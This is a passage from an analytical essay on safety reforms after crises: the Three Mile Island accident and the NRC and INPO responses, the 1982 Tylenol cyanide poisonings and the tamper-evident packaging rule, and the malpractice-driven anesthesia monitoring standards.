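President Jimmy Carter appointed the 12-member commission two weeks after the accident and named John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, as its chairman. The word "mindset" came up repeatedly in the testimony. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, used it five times in ten minutes. He described an assumption that an operator was "a force for good" and that leaving operators out of a safety analysis therefore made it more cautious.

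This assumption came partly from the accidents that engineers had chosen to study. The President's Commission explained that engineers had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could imagine, the break of a huge pipe, which requires a response so fast that machines must provide it automatically. A small leak develops slowly, so operators have time to act and also to make things worse. Because the industry had focused on preparing its equipment for large breaks, it had not prepared its operators for small ones.

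The NRC's classification of equipment had a similar gap. The agency applied strict requirements only to parts it considered "safety-related". The relief valve did not qualify because the block valve could do its job, and the block valve did not qualify because the relief valve was in front of it, so neither received a strict review.

The NRC's inspection office concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed the procedure for a loss of coolant. That was true, but for more than two hours the operators did not know they were losing coolant. The commission accepted that their actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It held the company, its suppliers and the NRC responsible.

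The commission especially criticized the NRC, which it found so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected overall safety. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each one without solving it. Its main inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. The commission also warned that more rules would not be enough, because companies had come to equate compliance with safety.

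The NRC commissioned a separate inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. It also blamed management more than equipment, and estimated that the core might have been within an hour of a meltdown when the crew closed the block valve.

### What Carter and Congress adopted

Kemeny's commission proposed to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. Carter instead kept the five commissioners, replaced the chairman and sent Congress a plan to give the chairman more power over the staff and full authority in emergencies. Congress let the plan take effect in 1980. Carter also gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead in planning for emergencies outside the plants, as the commission had recommended.

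Some members of the commission wanted a halt to new construction permits but could not win a majority. Anne Trunk, a local resident on the commission, voted against an open-ended pause and objected that nobody had shown how it would make plants safer. The commission instead recommended a safety review before each new permit or license. The NRC issued no new operating licenses for most of a year.

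It is hard to say whether Carter was right to keep five commissioners in charge of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Kemeny Commission considered the agency's existing structure unfit to ensure safety, yet the plants improved under a modified version of it. Perhaps a stronger chairman was enough, or perhaps the structure mattered less than the new requirements and the fear of another accident.

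### The NRC's action plan

The NRC sent its first emergency instructions to other plants within three days, but its haste led to conflicting orders. In April it ordered operators of similar reactors to keep at least two coolant pumps running in certain emergencies, and in July it ordered them to shut the pumps down.

A more considered plan followed in 1980, with about 371 requirements based on recommendations from several inquiries. The NRC matched these to individual plants, producing a list of 13,863 items. Some requirements addressed the exact failures of March 28. Reactors of this type now need reliable instruments to show the temperature above the core, how close the water is to boiling and how much water remains. New rules and guidance also covered staffing, operator examinations and simulator training.

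Operators also received a new kind of emergency procedure. The old procedures required them to identify the accident before choosing instructions, so a crew with the wrong diagnosis would follow the wrong instructions. The new ones specified what to do about symptoms such as falling pressure, whatever the cause.

The NRC had authorized its resident inspector program in 1977, before the accident, and afterward expanded it to at least two inspectors at each plant. Federal, state and local officials also began to take part in regular emergency drills.

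These changes made relations between the NRC and the industry more hostile. John Ahearne, whom Carter made chairman of the NRC after the accident, describes in *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident* (1989) how comfortable cooperation among engineers gave way to an adversarial relationship dominated by legal procedure.

The reform of the agency was incomplete. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, counted 62 high-priority generic safety issues since 1984 and found that the NRC had closed 33 of them without requiring any change. That does not prove neglect, because analysis can show that a suspected problem is minor, but the commission had criticized the agency for leaving this kind of issue unresolved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with restoring good safety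 practices at several troubled plants, but argues that the agency's own staff worked in conditions at least as bad as those it had corrected.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The commission also recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. The utilities had already begun to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in Atlanta in 1979. They had a strong reason to do so, because voters and regulators might respond to another serious accident by closing every plant, including the well-run ones. Each company therefore depended on the industry's worst operator to avoid an accident. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of INPO, takes its title from this predicament.

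INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and discuss the problems with the company's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It also analyzes incidents and sends the lessons to every plant, a service that other plants lacked after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse.

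INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives one another's ratings. A low rating embarrassed an executive in front of peers whose opinion mattered to him and gave them a reason to press him to improve. If that failed, the NRC could intervene with its legal powers. Rees argues that self-regulation depended on this threat.

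Insurance added a financial incentive. The utilities' own insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, though premiums are small compared with the cost of an idle reactor. In the 1980s, liability insurance from a different insurer cost the average reactor about $800,000 a year, and a poor safety record could add up to 30%, or $240,000. The President's Commission estimated that replacing the damaged reactor's electricity until January 1983 would cost at least $678 million, which is roughly $500,000 a day.

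INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that employees will speak openly, but this means the public cannot check them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential inquiry considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders told the inquiry how self-regulation had transformed their industry, though they were not neutral witnesses. The inquiry's explanation of why the oil industry had failed to do the same was more persuasive. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while lobbying against regulation, and one industry representative said its standards had fallen to the "lowest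 common denominator". The nuclear industry leaves its lobbying to a separate organization. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the inquiry as saying that INPO supplements strong government regulation.

Operators elsewhere founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after Chernobyl, and some writers have proposed an "INPO for AI".

### Peach Bottom

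The clearest test of INPO came at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining, and a year later they gave it the lowest rating. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted these events in a letter to the company's board that is now in the NRC's files. In April 1986 he met the company's top two executives to complain about a recent error with the control rods. He was concerned that the company had not trained its operators on similar events at other plants. INPO was now pressing a company to learn from the kind of warning that the industry had ignored before 1979.

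The executives were defensive, and little changed. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after receiving reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that NRC chairman Lando Zech later gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech. At an NRC meeting, Zech blamed the company's management for failing to correct "pervasive inattentiveness" in the control room.

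INPO had identified the bad management more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company act. Its evaluators apparently missed the worst behavior, and they raised the plant's rating from 5 to 4 after an evaluation in October 1986. In the company's later investigation, witnesses alleged that essentially all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown. They also described video games, rubber band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

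INPO had more influence once the NRC had closed the plant. In August 1987 the board's nuclear oversight committee asked Pate for a briefing, and he told it that the company's basic approach had not changed. In September INPO again gave the plant its lowest rating. Pate repeated the criticism in a letter of January 11, 1988, which INPO asked to have published. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a local campaign group. The group quotes INPO's description of the plant as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The plant did not restart until 1989. This sequence supports Rees's argument that INPO needs the NRC's backing.

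Later failures show the limits of both organizations. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem.

### Did the plants become safer?

American plants have had no further core melt, but trends in more common events are better evidence that safety improved. The average reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, or *trips*, a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Events the NRC classified as significant fell from about two per reactor in the mid-1980s to a small fraction of one by 2000.

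Trips matter because an accident can begin with one, as it did at Three Mile Island. The risk of core damage from trips is

trips per year × chance that a trip leads to core damage

so a sevenfold fall in trips would reduce this risk sevenfold even if operators and equipment responded no better than before. The hundredfold fall in overall risk that Wheatley and colleagues estimated would require better responses as well.

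The *capacity factor*, a plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, also rose. The national average was about 56% in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and 93% in 2023. Supporters often cite this rise as evidence of safety, since a reactor with frequent faults cannot run as much. But companies also lengthened the usual period between refuelings from 12 months to 18. If refueling takes two months, this change alone raises the share of time a reactor can run from 12/14 (86%) to 18/20 (90%), without making it any safer.

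Changes in the electricity market may also have contributed. Around 2000, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers, but an independent owner lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors had fewer and shorter outages.

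Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined whether the sales affected safety. She compared the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not:

effect = (sold after − sold before) − (unsold after − unsold before)

The subtraction removes improvements that all reactors shared. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Her estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, according to an LSE summary of her work (2014). A later analysis, *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, corrected several problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without the data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

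Market restructuring cannot explain most of the improvement. The median plant sale took place in 2001, after most of the fall in trips and rise in the capacity factor. Companies may have improved their plants earlier because they expected competition, but that would not explain the progress of the 1980s.

Dividing the credit between the NRC and INPO is much harder. Both covered every American plant from about 1980, so researchers cannot compare plants that faced only one of them. Operators were also gaining experience throughout this period, and the national figures cannot show the separate effects of experience and each reform. The reforms probably deserve a good deal of the credit, since many of them corrected known causes of the accident.

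### The dispute over costs

Critics argue that the reforms made nuclear power too expensive and left the country more dependent on coal. *Nuclear Transition*, a law review article, describes the main fallout from Three Mile Island as "financial, not radioactive". When the accident happened, the United States had 72 operating reactors, and another 92 had construction permits. Changing requirements forced companies to redesign and rebuild parts of unfinished plants while paying interest on their debt.

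The harm from coal could easily exceed the harm from the accident. Markandya and Wilkinson, writing in *The Lancet* in 2007, estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor now produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with such plants would cause

8 × 25 = 200 deaths a year

compared with the President's Commission's illustrative figure of 0.7 for the whole accident. In a 2017 paper in *Nature Energy*, the economist Edson Severnini studied two nuclear plants that the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down in 1985, during the period of stricter oversight. Coal plants replaced most of the electricity, and average birth weight appears to have fallen by about 5% in the most affected places.

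The market for new reactors had collapsed before the accident. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 2 in 1978, and they eventually canceled every one ordered after 1973. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and interest rates and construction costs had risen.

This reply only partly answers the complaint, because the new requirements still raised the cost of plants already under construction and may have led companies to abandon some of them. But more reliable reactors also displaced coal. Raising the capacity factor of 94 reactors from 56% to 93% adds as much electricity as building about 37 new ones. Critics who count the unfinished plants should also count whatever part of this gain the reforms produced.

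The government has adjusted the balance several times. In 1985 the NRC tightened its process for imposing new requirements on existing plants. A new requirement must generally improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. By 2025 the NRC was changing rapidly under further directions from Congress and the president, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

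## The Tylenol poisonings and tamper-evident packaging

In the autumn of 1982, someone put cyanide into bottles of Tylenol, a common painkiller. The US government published its main response about five weeks later, whereas the reforms after Three Mile Island took years and involved thousands of separate items. The basic rule on tamper-evident packaging remains in force.

### Seven deaths near Chicago

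On September 29, 1982, 12-year-old Mary Kellerman died in a Chicago suburb after taking a capsule of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol) from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Six other people in the area took contaminated capsules that day and died. Three of them, Adam Janus, his brother Stanley and Stanley's wife Theresa, had used the same bottle.

The deaths in one household helped officials find the cause quickly. Helen Jensen, a public health nurse, went to the Janus home and found a Tylenol bottle with six capsules missing and a receipt from the same day. An investigator smelled almonds, a sign of cyanide, when he opened the bottle. County toxicologists found that four of the 44 remaining capsules contained nearly three times a lethal dose. Paramedics had kept Kellerman's bottle, which came from the same production lot. By September 30, authorities were warning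 people not to take the capsules.

Each capsule had two hard gelatin halves that fitted together around a powder. Anyone could pull the halves apart, replace the powder and close the capsule again. The packaging met every federal requirement of the time, but a buyer could not tell whether someone had already opened the bottle.

Investigators still had to find out whether the capsules had been poisoned in the stores or at a factory, where better packaging would not help. Arthur Hayes, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained the evidence to a House subcommittee on October 15, in testimony kept in a file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983). The contaminated lots came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, and were made in three different months. All the cyanide deaths were around Chicago, and the amount of cyanide varied from capsule to capsule. The gelatin in the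 capsules begins to deteriorate after six or seven days of contact with cyanide. The poisoned capsules were months old but had only begun to deteriorate, so someone had added the cyanide recently, most likely after the bottles reached the shelves.

More than 1,100 FDA employees collected and tested over 1.5 million capsules in four days. They found one more poisoned bottle on a shelf in the Chicago area, which may have saved a life. They found no cyanide anywhere else.

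### The recall

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Tylenol capsules in stages. It recalled one lot nationwide on September 30 and a second on October 1, along with all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago. It extended the recall to all Tylenol capsules in the country on October 5, after tests found strychnine, another poison, in the bottle of a man in Oroville, California, who had fallen ill and later recovered.

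The recall covered 31 million bottles, according to Idaho News 6's *The Tylenol Murders*. Buhl (1984), in *Protecting Business Entities under the Federal Anti-Tampering Act*, puts the cost to the company at more than $100 million, or over $3 a bottle. Johnson & Johnson had not bought recall insurance, and the courts refused to make its liability insurers pay.

Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 8% after the poisonings. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) quotes a skeptic who doubted that advertising could save the brand. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company, said it expected to be judged on its response. The company announced Tylenol's return on November 11 and sold the new capsules in a triple-sealed package, with large discounts. Tylenol's market share recovered in less than a year. *The Global Threat of Counterfeit Drugs* concludes that the episode probably improved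 the company's reputation in the long term.

### One rule for the whole country

Local governments acted before the FDA. In early October, Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved an ordinance requiring sealed containers for all nonprescription drugs, and the city proposed a similar one (Hamm, 1983, *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*).

Local rules were a problem for companies that sold the same package everywhere. If one county required a plastic band around the cap and another required a foil seal under it, a manufacturer would have to package its products separately for each county or add every feature any county required. Hayes warned that conflicting laws could make it impracticable to sell some medicines nationally.

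The manufacturers therefore wanted federal regulation, and they asked for it at the House hearing, where members of Congress criticized the FDA for never having considered the danger (*Poison on the Shelves*, 2020). By then the industry's trade group, the Proprietary Association, had set up a committee at Hayes's suggestion, and its experts had identified suitable kinds of packaging. The FDA based its rule on their recommendations and overrode any state or local packaging requirement that was not identical to it.

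The FDA could act without Congress because it already had the power to set manufacturing standards for drugs. It had used this power to protect medicines against foreseeable contamination but not against tampering, which Hayes described as previously "uncommon and sporadic". The agency published a final rule on November 5 and invited comments afterward.

The first deadline for tamper-evident packaging, February 7, 1983, covered capsules, liquids and other products that were easy to poison. Tablets and suppositories had until May. From February 6, 1984, stores could not sell any of these products without the new packaging. The FDA staggered the deadlines so that companies would not all compete for the same packaging machines.

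The agency expected the new features to cost 1 to 2 cents a package. For about 2 billion packages a year, that came to

2 billion × $0.01 to $0.02 = $20 million to $40 million a year

for the whole industry. Johnson & Johnson's recall alone had cost as much as two and a half to five years of this.

### What "tamper-evident" means

A *tamper-evident* package shows whether someone has interfered with it but does not prevent them from doing so. The 1982 rule used the term "tamper-resistant", but its definition required only an indicator or barrier that would leave visible evidence if someone broke or removed it. The indicator or barrier also had to be distinctive, for example with a printed pattern or logo, so that a poisoner could not easily replace it.

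A poisoner could also remove a seal, and a buyer who did not know about the seal would not notice it was missing. The rule therefore required a label describing the seal, placed where it would remain if the seal was removed.

The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) changed the term "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident" because "resistant" could suggest that the package itself kept people safe. The agency rejected a proposal for packages that were hard to breach, since elderly and disabled people might stop using medicines they could not open.

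Tamper-evident packaging depends on buyers looking at it. The FDA considered a performance standard that would have had companies measure how likely people were to notice tampering within a certain time, but decided in 1998 that a standard might discourage new designs. The packaging rule therefore never required anyone to show that ordinary buyers would notice a broken seal, whereas child-resistant caps have to pass tests.

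### The Federal Anti-Tampering Act

Congress took longer than the FDA to act. In December 1982 it passed an anti-tampering measure as part of a larger crime bill, which President Ronald Reagan declined to sign. A separate anti-tampering bill became law in October 1983. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* states that Congress enacted the law in response to the Tylenol deaths.

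The Federal Anti-Tampering Act made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products to injure people or damage a business. It also covered false reports of dangerous tampering, which had become a problem. In October 1982 a woman in Michigan said she had found half a razor blade in a hot dog, and 13 similar reports followed within a week. The manufacturer recalled 350,000 pounds of hot dogs and ran them through metal detectors before one complainant admitted that she had inserted the blade herself. The other reports were apparently hoaxes too. The episode cost the company about $1 million, but only one of the 14 people was sentenced under state law, to ten days in jail.

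### The deaths of 1986 and the end of the open capsule

In February 1986, two years after the last packaging deadline, Diane Elsroth died in Yonkers, New York, after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling nonprescription medicines in capsules. It promoted caplets instead, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets that a poisoner cannot open and refill.

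That June two people near Seattle, Bruce Nickell and Sue Snow, died after taking capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller, that contained cyanide. In 1988 a jury convicted Nickell's wife, Stella, who had wanted his life insurance money and did not know Snow. She was the first person convicted under the federal tampering law and received a 90-year sentence.

The FDA responded in 1989 by amending its rule to require two protective features on packages of two-piece capsules, unless the manufacturer had sealed the capsules themselves. Two more people in Washington State died in February 1991 after taking fake capsules of Sudafed, a decongestant. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) lists the signs they could have noticed. The fake capsules were too large and lacked the brand's name and blue band. The package also showed evidence of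 tampering, as the rule intended, because someone had cut the foil and its lot number did not match the one on the box.

After these deaths the FDA considered banning two-piece capsules from nonprescription medicines. It decided against a ban because some drugs work only in capsules, many people find them easier to swallow, and buyers might wrongly conclude that everything else was safe. Instead, in 1998 it required manufacturers to seal all of these capsules, for example with a gelatin band around the join.

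### Whether the packaging saved lives

The Chicago murders stopped at the beginning of October 1982, four months before the first deadline for the new packaging, so the packaging cannot have ended them. Nobody knows whether the killer would have tried again, because the police have never identified the killer. James Lewis, who went to prison for demanding $1 million from Johnson & Johnson to stop the killings, denied committing them and died in 2023. In September 2026 an Idaho sheriff's office reported a possible link to a chemist who had died of cyanide poisoning in Boise in December 1982. CBS News' *Boise's "Unknown Wanderer" is identified after 43 years* reports that the office did not name him as a suspect and could not place him in Chicago at the time of the murders. The Illinois State Police said that investigators had examined the idea several years earlier and found no evidence of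 a connection, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Arlington Heights police respond to 'possible connection' between Idaho cold case*.

There were also too few deaths to show a trend. In accounts from 1994 and 1998, the FDA mentions seven deaths in 1982, three in 1986 and two in 1991. Before 1982 such killings were so rare that the agency had not prepared for them, so even a rule that prevented every one could not have produced a measurable fall.

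Copycat crimes make the count even harder to interpret. The FDA received 270 reports of tampering in the month after the Chicago deaths but judged only 36 to be genuine. The publicity that led to the rule also inspired imitators, so tampering could have risen just as the rule was introduced and fallen as the publicity faded, whatever effect the packaging had.

The FDA said in 1998 that the 1982 rule had reduced the risk "significantly", but it didn't estimate how many lives the rule had saved and said it couldn't predict how many the new sealing requirement would save. If the 1982 rule prevented one death a year, it cost $20 million to $40 million per life saved, which is expensive for a safety regulation. That calculation excludes the rule's other benefits, such as fewer recalls and greater public confidence in medicines.

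The evidence is strongest for the move away from open capsules. In 1994 the FDA stated that every known death from contaminated nonprescription drugs had involved two-piece capsules. By then fewer than 50 products still used them, and manufacturers had already sealed 75% to 90% of those. Switching to caplets and sealed capsules probably made these murders much harder to commit, because it removed the method behind all the known deaths. Much of the credit belongs to companies that abandoned capsules before any rule required them to.

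The packaging rule easily meets the other criteria for an effective reform. The FDA noted a high level of compliance, and the rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in August 2026, under the title *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products*.

### Why the reform came so quickly

The FDA could act within weeks partly because sealed packaging already existed. Manufacturers had used it since the early 1900s to discourage theft and to stop customers from sampling products or switching caps to get a lower price. The agency estimated that 10% to 30% of the packages covered by the rule already met its definition.

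The companies also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Frightened customers could stop buying Tylenol immediately, and competitors could see from its loss of three-quarters of its market share what a poisoning could cost. Buyers could see a seal, so a company that spent 2 cents on one could hope to win some of them back. Child-resistant caps came more slowly. Young children were already dying from household poisons in the early 1960s, but the government first tried to teach adults to store the poisons safely and did not turn to special packaging until 1970. Those deaths happened one at a time, in homes, and did not threaten any one brand in the same way.

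The FDA published its original packaging rule six days before Johnson & Johnson announced Tylenol's comeback, but popular accounts often give the company nearly all the credit. The Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, says the company began to introduce the new packaging within weeks and dates the federal guidelines to 1989, the year the rule was amended. That date makes the company appear to have been years ahead of the government.

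The company deserves credit for a costly recall and for selling sealed bottles months before the deadline. But a local nurse linked the Janus family's deaths to the bottle, county toxicologists identified the poison, Cook County passed the first packaging requirement, and the trade association's experts helped design the federal one. The FDA expected many manufacturers to adopt better packaging even without a rule. The regulation probably helped most by extending the change to companies that had not suffered a poisoning and giving them all the same standard.

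The industry's support had limits. After the later poisonings, the Proprietary Association fought proposals to outlaw capsules, according to *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort*, an article in the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet. The association offered rewards of up to $700,000 for help in catching the poisoners and worked on further packaging improvements, such as boxes that tear more easily. The FDA did not require sealed capsules until 16 years after the Chicago deaths, when it believed only about 22 products still used unsealed ones.

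## Anesthesia: malpractice claims and monitoring standards

American anesthesiologists reformed their practice mostly between 1982 and 1986, without a law requiring it. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* cites an estimate of about 5,000 deaths a year from general anesthesia in the United States in the 1970s. The Tylenol murders killed seven people and became national news within days, but deaths under anesthesia happened one at a time in separate hospitals, and no single case forced anyone to act.

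Patients under general anesthesia often cannot breathe for themselves, because the drugs suppress breathing or paralyze the muscles. The anesthesiologist may put a tube into the windpipe and connect it to a machine that supplies oxygen. If a hose comes loose, or the tube goes into the esophagus instead, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes.

### Cooper's study of errors

Researchers had been studying anesthesia deaths for about 20 years when Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, began studying errors whether or not they had harmed anyone. He adapted critical incident analysis, a method already used in aviation. For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), his team conducted 47 interviews with staff and trainee anesthesiologists at one urban teaching hospital and collected descriptions of 359 preventable incidents, ranging from faulty instruments to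 a disconnected hose that killed a patient.

Human error accounted for 82% of the incidents and equipment failure for 14%. The most common problem was a disconnection in the breathing circuit, the hoses between the patient and the machine. Others included accidental changes in gas flow and mixed-up syringes. Cooper's team found poor equipment design contributed to many of the human errors. For example, turning the wrong knob because two knobs feel alike counts as human error, but a better design could prevent it.

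The percentages reflect what anesthesiologists at one hospital remembered and were willing to report, so they do not measure how often errors happened. They still gave doctors a list of specific problems to fix. In *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, Pierce ranks the work among a few pivotal events in making anesthesia safer.

### Television and insurance premiums

Ellison Pierce, a Boston anesthesiologist, had been collecting files on anesthesia accidents since 1962, when his department assigned him a lecture on the subject. By 1982 he was first vice president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). On April 22 of that year, ABC's *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". It featured a patient left in a coma after an anesthesiologist turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide. Pierce (2007), in *Looking Back*, calls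 the program a watershed and says it prompted him to set up a patient safety committee within the ASA.

Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to act. Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, reports that they made up 3% of insured physicians in the early 1980s but accounted for 11% of the money that insurers paid for injuries to patients. The average anesthesiologist therefore cost insurers about four times as much as the average physician in other fields:

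(11 / 3) ÷ (89 / 97) = 4.0

By 1985 the average anesthesiologist's malpractice premium was $18,112 a year, according to Medical Economics. Many doctors wanted laws that would limit lawsuits. Pierce argued that preventing accidents was just as important for controlling premiums.

The broadcast probably hastened the reforms but did not start them. Cooper's research, the rise in premiums, and the monitoring rules that Harvard's hospitals later adopted all had other origins.

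### The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation

In 1984, Cooper, his department head Richard Kitz, and Pierce, who was then president of the ASA, hosted an international meeting in Boston on preventable anesthesia deaths and injuries. About 50 people attended. Afterward, Pierce proposed an independent foundation because he thought a small organization could act faster than a large professional society and speak more openly about accidents.

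The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) was incorporated in October 1985. *The APSF at 25 Pioneering Success in Safety, But Challenges Remain* (Eichhorn, 2010) lists its first funders as the American Society of Anesthesiologists (which gave $100,000), the equipment company Ohmeda, and a foundation linked to another equipment company, Puritan Bennett. The chief executives of the two companies became APSF's vice president and treasurer. Nurse anesthetists, insurers and FDA officials also had seats on its board. This brought together most of the people who could make anesthesia safer, but it also gave manufacturers a voice in an organization that would soon promote using more monitors.

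The foundation funded research and mailed the first issue of its newsletter to 45,000 people in March 1986. It decided not to set standards itself. It still operates, and its *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* acknowledges that many of the concerns in the early newsletters have recurred over the decades.

### Learning from finished lawsuits

Pierce also started the ASA's Closed Claims Project, which used malpractice claims to study the causes of injuries. Severe injuries were rare at any one hospital, but insurers had files on cases from across the country. A file on a finished, or closed, claim typically contained the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert opinions and the amount paid.

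Volunteer anesthesiologists visited the insurers, read the files and filled in a standard form on each case. The project's researchers then checked the forms for consistency. If a researcher questioned a volunteer's judgment about the cause of an injury or the quality of care, a second researcher examined the case, and three researchers settled any remaining disagreement. The database did not include the names of patients, doctors or hospitals.

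The method could reveal patterns that individual doctors were unlikely to notice. Among the first 900 claims, researchers found 14 in which young, healthy patients had suffered sudden cardiac arrest under spinal anesthesia. Six died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. The researchers suspected that chest compressions alone had not pushed enough blood to the brain and recommended giving epinephrine (adrenaline) early.

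Robert Caplan and colleagues reported the most important finding in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990). Of 1,541 claims, 522 (34%) involved respiratory problems, and 85% of these ended in death or brain damage. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the respiratory injuries. Inadequate ventilation was the largest group, followed by breathing tubes placed in the esophagus and difficulty placing the tube. Doctors commonly checked a tube's position by listening for breath sounds, but in 48% of the esophageal cases where the records documented this check, they wrongly concluded from it that the tube was in the right place.

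*Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) covered injuries of every kind. Reviewers judged that additional monitors, whether or not they were available at the time, could have prevented the injury in 31.5% of the 1,097 cases with enough information. They thought that a pulse oximeter and a carbon dioxide monitor together could have prevented 93% of these injuries, or about 29% of those in all 1,097 cases. However, the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and accidents usually look more preventable in hindsight.

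A more basic flaw is that the project's data cannot be used to calculate the risk of an injury. That risk is the number of injuries divided by the number of anesthetics, but insurers did not know how many anesthetics their doctors had given, and many injured patients never filed a claim.

This makes trends hard to interpret. Claims for death or brain damage fell from 56% of all claims in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. But suppose the number of these severe claims had stayed at 56 while the number of other claims rose from 44 to 125. The severe share would then have been

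56 / (56 + 125) = 31%

even though anesthesia had become no safer. Cheney believed that severe injuries really had become less common, because premiums had fallen significantly since the mid-1980s. He also noted that inadequate ventilation had become a less frequent cause of the severe injuries, while difficulty in placing the tube, which better monitors would not be expected to prevent, had stayed about as frequent. That contrast is some evidence in favor of monitoring, though Cheney warned that claims data could not prove it.

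### The Harvard standards

Harvard's teaching hospitals insured themselves against malpractice, so they paid for their own accidents. When their insurance organization asked whether major anesthesia accidents were preventable, a committee chaired by John Eichhorn reviewed past cases and concluded that closer monitoring would help. The nine hospitals adopted mandatory standards in mid-1985, and the committee published them in 1986.

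Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, list the main requirements:

- An anesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout.
- Staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and display the heart's electrical activity continuously.
- They had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, by one or more of the listed methods.
- They had to use an alarm for disconnected hoses when a machine was breathing for the patient, and an oxygen analyzer on every anesthesia machine.

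Many anesthesiologists already did these things, but the claims files showed that even basic monitoring was missing in many accidents. Eichhorn and his colleagues expected resistance to mandatory rules but met none. The standards were affordable, and the committee had consulted the doctors who would have to follow them. Doctors also had reason to fear that outsiders would impose worse rules.

The ASA adopted similar national standards in October 1986. No law required anesthesiologists to follow them, but Islam and Auerbach report that almost all did. In the nuclear industry, INPO had needed the backing of the NRC's legal powers. Anesthesiologists had no comparable regulator, but any who ignored the standards would have had trouble defending a malpractice suit.

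At first the national standards encouraged pulse oximetry but did not require it. The ASA later made it mandatory, and then also required carbon dioxide monitoring to confirm the position of a breathing tube. Cheney says closed claims were the only substantial national evidence the ASA's committee had when it wrote these requirements.

### What the monitors detect

A *pulse oximeter* measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip or earlobe. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light and more infrared, so the device can estimate the oxygen level from the ratio of red to infrared absorption. It uses the part of the signal that varies with the pulse, which comes from the arteries.

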